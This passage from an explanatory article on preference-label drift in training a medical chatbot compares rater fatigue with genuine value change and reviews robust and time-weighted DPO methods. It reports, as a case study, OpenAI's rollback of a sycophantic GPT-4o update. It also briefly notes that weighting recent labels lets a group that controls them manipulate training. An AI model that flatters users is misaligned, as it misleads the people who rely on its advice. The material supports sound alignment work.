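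2. Check for a mix shift and turnover, using the reward model's predictions for the new items and each rater's own record.
3. Read the log of changes to guidelines, pay, quotas and rating software, and compare the dates with the estimated start of the shift.
4. Have original and new raters judge the same old anchor items.
5. Have the reference panel judge those items too.
6. If the shift is still unexplained, or the panel has moved as well, put the question of a target change to whoever has the right to decide it.

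The second and third steps need only existing records, while the fourth and fifth require new labels. Skipping ahead can make the later results misleading. If the company overlooks a change in the guidelines, the original and new raters may both vote differently, and it could mistake this for a change in the public's values. The decision about the target comes last because a committee that sees only falling votes for caution might change the target to match a habit of tired raters. A known event, such as a regulator withdrawing a drug, can justify going straight to that decision.

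Repeating the measurement takes longer when the shift is small. The company needs about 650 fresh anchor judgments to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in agreement from 80% to 76%, with a 5% risk of confirming a false alarm. At 100 judgments a day, that takes about a week. NIST also lists worn reference objects among the causes of an alarm. The equivalent here is an anchor item whose accepted answer is out of date.

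### Updating the odds

Most results fit more than one explanation, but the company can use Bayes' rule to combine each result with what it believed beforehand. Suppose that, based on past alarms, the company puts the chance of a mix shift at 50%, rater drift at 35% and a target change at 15%. It then finds that its raters' judgments of anchor items have moved but the reference panel's have not.

A mix shift should not change judgments of fixed items, so the company gives this combination a probability of only 0.05 under that explanation. Drift caused by the job would often produce the combination, so its probability under that explanation is 0.8. A change in values should usually shift the panel's judgments too, so the probability is 0.1 under that one. To get the updated chances, the company multiplies each probability by the prior chance of its explanation, then divides by the sum of the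 products, 0.32.

| Explanation | Chance before | Probability of the results | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix shift | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 7.8% |
| Rater drift | 35% | 0.8 | 0.280 | 87.5% |
| Target change | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 4.7% |

Rater drift is now about 88% likely. If the panel had moved too, the probabilities might be 0.02, 0.1 and 0.8. The chance of a target change would then rise to 73%, with rater drift at 21% and a mix shift at 6%. That 73% is only the chance that people's values have changed in a way the target is meant to follow, so somebody would still have to decide whether to revise the target.

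All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the panel. If the panel consists of the company's own doctors, its judgments might well stay the same while the public's values change. Raising the 0.1 in the table to 0.4 to allow for this puts the probability of rater drift at 77% and that of a target change at 16%, close to the target change's starting probability. The calculation also assumes a single cause, so when several act together, the company should estimate how much of the fall each one explains.

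### Retraining raters and setting labels aside

If raters have misread the guidelines, retraining them will improve future labels. It won't help tired raters, who need shorter shifts or lower quotas. The company should first check that its training materials match the current target, or it may teach raters to abandon a standard it now wants.

The labels the raters have already produced are a separate problem. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, describes removing out-of-control data and recalculating the control limits if the user finds the cause and can prevent it from recurring. A company that removes data without finding the cause may just be deleting results it dislikes.

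The company should also set aside all the labels from the affected raters, topics and dates, including those that look right. For example, 1,000 suspect labels might contain 600 votes for the cautious answer and 400 for the bolder one. If the company removes half of the bolder votes as errors, the cautious answer has 600 of the remaining 800 votes, or 75%, a larger share than before the drift. The company should keep the removed labels in storage, because later evidence may show that the raters were right.

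### Training methods that expect errors

Instead of removing labels, the company can use a training method that allows for mistakes. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is large when the model considers the recorded choices improbable. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that adjusts a chatbot straight from the labels. They assume that every label has the same chance, ε, of having been reversed at random, and that ε is below one half:

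corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10%, this is 1.125 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss on its reverse. Averaged over random reversals, it equals the loss that error-free labels would have given. The correction raises the proven limit on the model's error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a 10% error rate and 5 at 40%. The theory assumes ε is known, but in practice the company would try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out labels.

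Rater drift shifts votes in a particular direction, whereas random label reversals pull every vote towards an even split. Random reversals at a rate of 25% would turn a 70% vote for the cautious answer into 60%, as in the medical example, but they would also turn a 30% vote into 40%. Raters who had grown tired of caution would instead lower the 30% to about 22%. The company can therefore distinguish the two by looking at pairs where the bolder answer was already ahead. If it corrected the 22% for random errors at a rate of 25%, it would infer a true share below zero and push the chatbot even further from caution.

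Experiments show the same weakness. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated choices that depended on known weights for several features. When they reversed some choices at random, the corrected method lowered the relative error in the estimated weights from 0.632 to 0.406. When they instead made the reversals depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle between the estimated and true weights was about 34 degrees with both ordinary DPO and the corrected method. With error-free labels, it was about 9 degrees.

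Luo and colleagues also propose a method that estimates the reliability of each label and gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. They used it to train a small language model after randomly reversing 10% to 30% of the labels. The model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels 53% to 55% of the time. Against the same baseline, ordinary DPO on the altered labels won only 46% of the time with 10% of labels reversed and 35% with 30% reversed. But when the reversals depended on a feature, the new method reduced the angle only to about 32 degrees.

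After a target change, such a method could do harm. The predictions of a model trained mostly on old labels will conflict with labels that express the new standard, so the method may discount the labels the model should learn from. A single label also gives little evidence of whether it is an error. If 70% of careful raters would choose the cautious answer and reversed labels are as common as correct ones, even the best possible test misclassifies a label 30% of the time.

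In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) reversed labels according to length so that the data favoured shorter answers, which is closer to the case of raters who lose patience with long answers. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better answer in test pairs. Dr. DPO, a noise-robust method, guards against the worst plausible errors in the data.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO, random reversals | Dr. DPO, random reversals | Ordinary DPO, reversals by length | Dr. DPO, reversals by length |
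|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Robust training works much better against scattered careless errors than against a bias that many raters share. Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO at every rate of random reversal, and also when 10% of the labels were reversed by length. When 20% or more were reversed by length, it did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing. Cho and colleagues had more success by giving less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens sharply after a small change to the model. Their method scored 58.3% at a 20% reversal rate, but only matched ordinary DPO at 40%.

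### Giving recent labels more weight

After a target change, the company can reduce the influence of its old labels. Son and colleagues presented a method for this, non-stationary DPO, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It starts from a Bradley-Terry formula in which each answer's score can change with time:

P(rater prefers A to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A at t − score of B at t)))

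The method estimates only the scores at the present time, T. It asks how probable each past choice would be under those present scores, and gives older choices less say:

total loss = sum over all labels of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−ln P)

Here P is the probability of the recorded choice under the present scores, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In several experiments Son and colleagues set γ at 0.95, so a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. If each step has the same number of labels, a long record has about the same total weight as 20 steps of labels at full weight. Setting γ to 1 gives every label equal weight, as in ordinary DPO.

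As in ordinary DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to produce it now than before training. Each label pushes the chatbot towards the chosen answer, and the push is stronger when the label is recent and the chatbot scores the rejected answer higher.

For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting chatbot can fall short of the best one for present preferences. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for methods designed for preferences that never change. The proof requires a known cap on the total change in preferences, and the higher this cap is, the faster the method should discount old labels.

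Each experiment covered 100 time steps and imposed a known change. Except for those with artificial choices, they all used a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the trained model favoured the same answer as the newest preferences.

| Data | Imposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices | Gradual, over the middle third of the record | Accuracy above 80% with γ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97 |
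| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from US opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | Accuracy above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time |
| General prompts | Sudden, from one reward model's choices to another's | Up to 20 points ahead of ordinary DPO when the change was late and reversed nearly all labels |
| Prompts that invite harmful answers | Gradual, from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points ahead of ordinary DPO |

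A simpler remedy, adding the date to each prompt, made little difference in the survey test. When preferences did not change, the new method performed as well as ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm even if a company doesn't know whether its data contain a shift.

That conclusion holds only if the newest labels are right, because Son and colleagues score every method against present preferences. Suppose the medical company has seven equal monthly batches in which votes for caution fall steadily from 70% to 60%. The average is 65% if every month counts equally, and about 61.6% if each month counts half as much as the next. Favoring recent months in this way cuts the error from five points to about 1.6 if the target has changed to 60%, but raises it to about 8.4 if the raters have drifted and 70% is still right.

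The imposed changes were also far larger than the one in the medical example. With general prompts, the method had no advantage unless more than 70% of the labels reversed. A fall from 70% to 60% doesn't reverse the majority on a pair, so a test that counts only which answer the model favours could miss it.

Son and colleagues note that the method could learn the preferences of any chosen date, not just the present, by discounting labels from before and after it. A company that had found rater drift could choose the last month it trusted. The choice of date would then depend on the investigation rather than the training method.

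### Revising the target and starting again

If someone with the authority to change the target has done so, the company should rewrite the guidelines, retrain the raters and replace the accepted answers to affected anchor items. It can then relabel the old comparisons on the affected topics or give them less weight, and keep the rest. The charts for those topics need a new baseline, which should start only after raters have learned the new guidelines.

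NIST allows laboratories to set new limits when they can't bring a process back under control. This is risky for preference labels, since a company that resets its baseline because its raters are still tired will treat the effects of their fatigue as normal. It should reset the baseline only after a documented change in the target, or after it has accounted for a harmless change in the prompts or the team.

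The new baseline will also become outdated. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that periodic retraining replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system goes on optimising for a fixed standard until the next update. More frequent reviews would shorten the time between updates, but they would also give the company more chances to adopt a passing bias.

### Which mistake costs more?

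The updated odds don't settle what to do, because following drifted labels and ignoring a real change in values may do different amounts of harm. The company should follow the new labels only if

chance of target change × harm of ignoring it > chance of rater drift × harm of following it

If the panel has not moved, rater drift is about 19 times as likely as a target change, so following the labels is justified only if ignoring a real change would be about 19 times as harmful as following drift. If the panel has moved, a target change is 3.4 times as likely as drift. That may be enough to change the chatbot's advice on colds, but perhaps not on chest pain, where following tired raters could mean missed heart attacks.

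Freezing outdated values causes harm that builds slowly and may be hard to see. Users keep getting advice that doctors or the public no longer accept. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that a widely used chatbot may also keep its users holding the older values.

But an AI that keeps learning from its users can also entrench their views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each gather evidence about an unknown quantity and consult an AI. The AI learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a summary, which each person treats as independent evidence. People therefore count their own evidence again when the AI repeats it, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

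The group becomes sure of a wrong answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Trust here is the weight one party gives another's stated belief, with 1 meaning full weight. With 100 people, the loop runs away if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. Below that threshold, the group finds the truth. The threshold is not a forecast for real chatbots, because the model leaves out conversations between people and anything the AI knows from sources other than its users.

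Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety took a downward turn at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Over the whole year, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage, and less varied messages don't show that anyone's beliefs became false or fixed.

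If the loop exists, fresh labels may partly repeat what people learned from the last chatbot. Favouring the newest labels also makes deliberate manipulation easier. With 100 equal batches and γ at 0.95, the last five batches carry about 23% of the weight, compared with 5% if all batches counted equally, so a group that controlled them would have more than four times as much influence.

A company that has followed bad feedback can sometimes undo the mistake quickly. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It changed the model's standing instructions the following Sunday night, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. It could act within days because it still had that version and the problem was obvious. But a medical chatbot that became slightly less cautious each month might attract no complaints until someone was harmed.

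### When to hold new labels back

While the company investigates, it can keep collecting labels but leave them out of training. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against the performance lost by keeping a model trained on old data. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) similarly bases the decision on the cost of retraining and average performance over a chosen period, instead of triggering retraining at every detected shift. For preference labels, the company must also account for the expected harm of training on bad ones.

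Suppose the next version of the medical chatbot will be used for 12 weeks, and each week of advice by the wrong standard counts as one unit of harm. Before any checks, the chance of rater drift is 35%, so the expected harm from training on the new labels is 0.35 × 12, or 4.2 units. Each week of delay does one unit of harm if the target has changed (a 15% chance). It might do a tenth of a unit if the cause is a mix shift (a 50% chance), because the chatbot misses useful examples. The expected harm from delay is then 0.15 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.1, or 0.2 units a week.

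A two-week hold loses 0.4 units and could prevent a loss of 4.2. A hold is worthwhile for up to 21 weeks if the checks would catch every case of drift, and for up to about ten weeks if they would catch only half. The company should therefore set an end date when the hold begins and limit it to the topics and raters that the alarm concerns.

A hold is most useful when drift is likely, the checks are quick, and the next training run would be hard to reverse. It is a poor choice when the company already knows that the chatbot's old advice is dangerous. If a regulator withdraws a drug, the company can change the chatbot's standing instructions the same day and still hold back the labels until it has checked them.

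The pressure to skip the hold will be greatest when users like the new version. After releasing a sycophantic update that test users had liked, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour concerns even when user tests look good.
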